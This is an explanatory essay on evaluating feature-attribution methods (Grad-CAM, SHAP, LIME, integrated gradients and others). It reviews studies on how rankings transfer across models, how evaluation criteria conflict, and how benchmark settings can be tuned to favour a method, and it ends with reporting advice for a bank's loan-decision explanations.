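The best evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They used six convolutional networks, an older type of image model, and four datasets of aerial photographs, food, everyday objects and scenes. They removed pixels in order of attribution, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell. This produced 26 rankings.

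They then compared some of these rankings and called a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What differed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
| --- | --- |
| The model | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Whether the most or least relevant pixels went first | 0 of 9 |

Small differences between neighbouring methods can't explain this. If all eight methods swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.90. Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well on one network trained on everyday objects but came third from last on the same type of network trained on food.

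For one network trained on aerial photographs, the ranking of methods was nearly the same after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of a single training run. A company can therefore probably keep its choice of method while it continues a training run, but this result doesn't cover a new run on new data.

Duan and colleagues combined the 26 rankings into a leaderboard, which is more useful for ruling out a bad method than for picking the best one. The gap between two methods' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring method outranks the other. Gradient × Input came first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07, so Gradient × Input should outrank integrated gradients in only about 56% of cases. Deconvolution came last with −3.97, and even the next-worst method should outrank it in about 95% of cases.

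*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) extended the comparison to vision transformers, which Meta-Rank left out. It tested 13 methods on eight models and concluded that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative were the best at locating objects on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did badly on transformers with a form of attention that needs less compute. This test used boxes around the objects, and a stricter test with exact outlines showed that much of their lead did not reflect accurate localisation.

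Some of the instability in both studies may come from the tests, since removing pixels can affect one model very differently from another. Neither study tried to match a stand-in to a particular model, so a well-matched stand-in might still work. But given these results, a tester can't assume that the method that did best on a published benchmark will also do best on a bank's model.

### When criteria conflict

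A method can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on satellite and aerial images. Occlusion scored highest on one faithfulness test, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for first on another. On one of the other metrics, random scores averaged 0.97, higher than every method. Testers should therefore check how random scores do on a criterion before giving it any weight.

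Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combined explanations from LIME, SHAP and ANCHOR, which looks for conditions that nearly guarantee a prediction. They scored each explanation on simplicity, stability and faithfulness. They then used a formula called TOPSIS to give more weight to explanations close to the best result on each criterion and far from the worst, and merged the weighted rankings into one. The table shows average ranks over ten applicants from the German Credit dataset, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

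| Explanation | Simplicity | Stability | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| ANCHOR | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Combined | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The choice between SHAP and ANCHOR depends on how much weight each of the three criteria gets. If they count equally, SHAP wins with an average rank of 2.1, against 2.7 for ANCHOR. If simplicity gets more than half the weight and the other two criteria share the rest equally, ANCHOR wins. Chatterjee and colleagues used equal weights because they saw "insufficient information or consensus" for anything else. Stating the weights doesn't justify them, though it does let readers disagree with them.

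The simplicity score also has a flaw. For d features with ranks R₁ to R_d, it is

(Σ 1/Rᵢ) · log(d + 1) · (1 + 0.5 × standard deviation of the ranks)

All rankings of the same d features without ties get the same simplicity score, because their ranks are always 1 to d. Methods 1 and 2 would therefore score the same. Two explanations of the same model can score differently only if at least one contains ties, so a third of the weight in this comparison went to how the methods and the software handle ties.

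Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the combined ranking to avoid the worst result on any criterion. On another credit dataset, PAKDD2010, the combined ranking had the best average rank for simplicity but tied with ANCHOR for the worst on faithfulness. A bank that owes applicants accurate reasons shouldn't accept that trade-off. It could instead set a minimum for faithfulness and choose among the methods that meet it by stability or computing time. Setting the minimum also takes judgement, but it prevents an inaccurate explanation from being chosen for its simplicity.

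### Settings that favour a method

Someone who wants a particular method to win can often make it win by choosing the test's settings. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) listed common choices for three settings of a deletion test: how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalise the attributions. They then searched the 18 resulting combinations for the one that most favoured each method.

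The table shows the results for a dataset of chest X-rays, where a lower score is better.

| Settings | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Kernel SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour plain gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

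The researchers could make each method rank first by choosing among commonly used settings. This didn't work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where plain gradients stayed ahead whichever method the researchers tried to favour.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all the plausible settings. This makes the results harder to manipulate, but someone still has to decide which settings are plausible, and unsuitable ones count as much as suitable ones. Averaging can also reverse a result. Plain gradients had the best ImageNet score with the starting settings but the worst average rank.

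*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) applies a similar remedy to image thresholds by scoring methods over the whole range instead of at one cutoff. This prevents a tester from picking a convenient threshold, but the score then includes thresholds that nobody would use.

Fixing the settings before seeing any results takes less work and keeps the test relevant to how the method will be used. But a tester may already know from published work which settings favour a method, and could choose those, so the tester should also give a reason for each setting. The most convincing approach is to name one main test in advance, choose the method by that test, and then publish the results for the other plausible settings. If a different method wins under many of them, readers will know that the choice depends heavily on the settings.

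### One method, two or none

A tester should choose a single method if it wins the main test on every stand-in that resembles the deployed model, by a margin that matters to the user and that noise can't explain. This also requires that tests on the deployed model itself don't clearly contradict the result.

It makes sense to keep two methods when they measure different things. A bank could give its engineers gradients and its applicants Shapley values. It should label each with what it measures and not average them, because the average of a slope and a contribution measures neither.

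If two methods are meant to measure the same thing and neither proves better, the tester can choose to report only the results they agree on. After checking reasons A and B on the model, the bank could give an applicant those two and say that the third is uncertain. This doesn't work if the law or the bank's policy requires three reasons.

The tester should choose neither method when the disputed part of the ranking would determine what someone does and no test suited to the use can settle it. Suppose the bank will stop collecting either C or D, the methods disagree about which matters less, and the stand-ins split evenly between the methods. The bank would do better to compare the model's predictions with and without each feature than to trust either ranking. For decisions with serious consequences, it could also replace the model with one simple enough to interpret directly.

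### What to report

Readers can't interpret an agreement score without knowing how the tester calculated it. A report on the loan officer's three reasons could look like this, with invented details for the reruns.

| Item | Entry | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Exact contributions to this prediction, relative to each feature's mean | A reference based on coefficients would favour Method 2 |
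| Signed or absolute ranking | Absolute values, for both the reference and the methods | Strongly negative features move from the bottom to the top |
| k | 3, because the bank gives three reasons | Method 2 wins at k = 2 |
| Measure | Feature agreement | Rank agreement at k = 3 favours Method 2 |
| Margin | 0.01 on the reference scores, set before the test | A margin of 0.18 would excuse Method 2's error |
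| Tie rule | If near-tied features fall on both sides of the cut, either counts as correct | Alphabetical order could otherwise decide the result |
| Chance level | 0.50 for a random ranking | Method 2's score of 0.67 looks better than it is |
| Reruns | Ten per method, with new random seeds and background rows; Method 1 scored 1.00 and Method 2 scored 0.67 in every run | A single run could be lucky |

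If the test used a stand-in, the report should also describe how the stand-in was matched to the deployed model and which differences remain.
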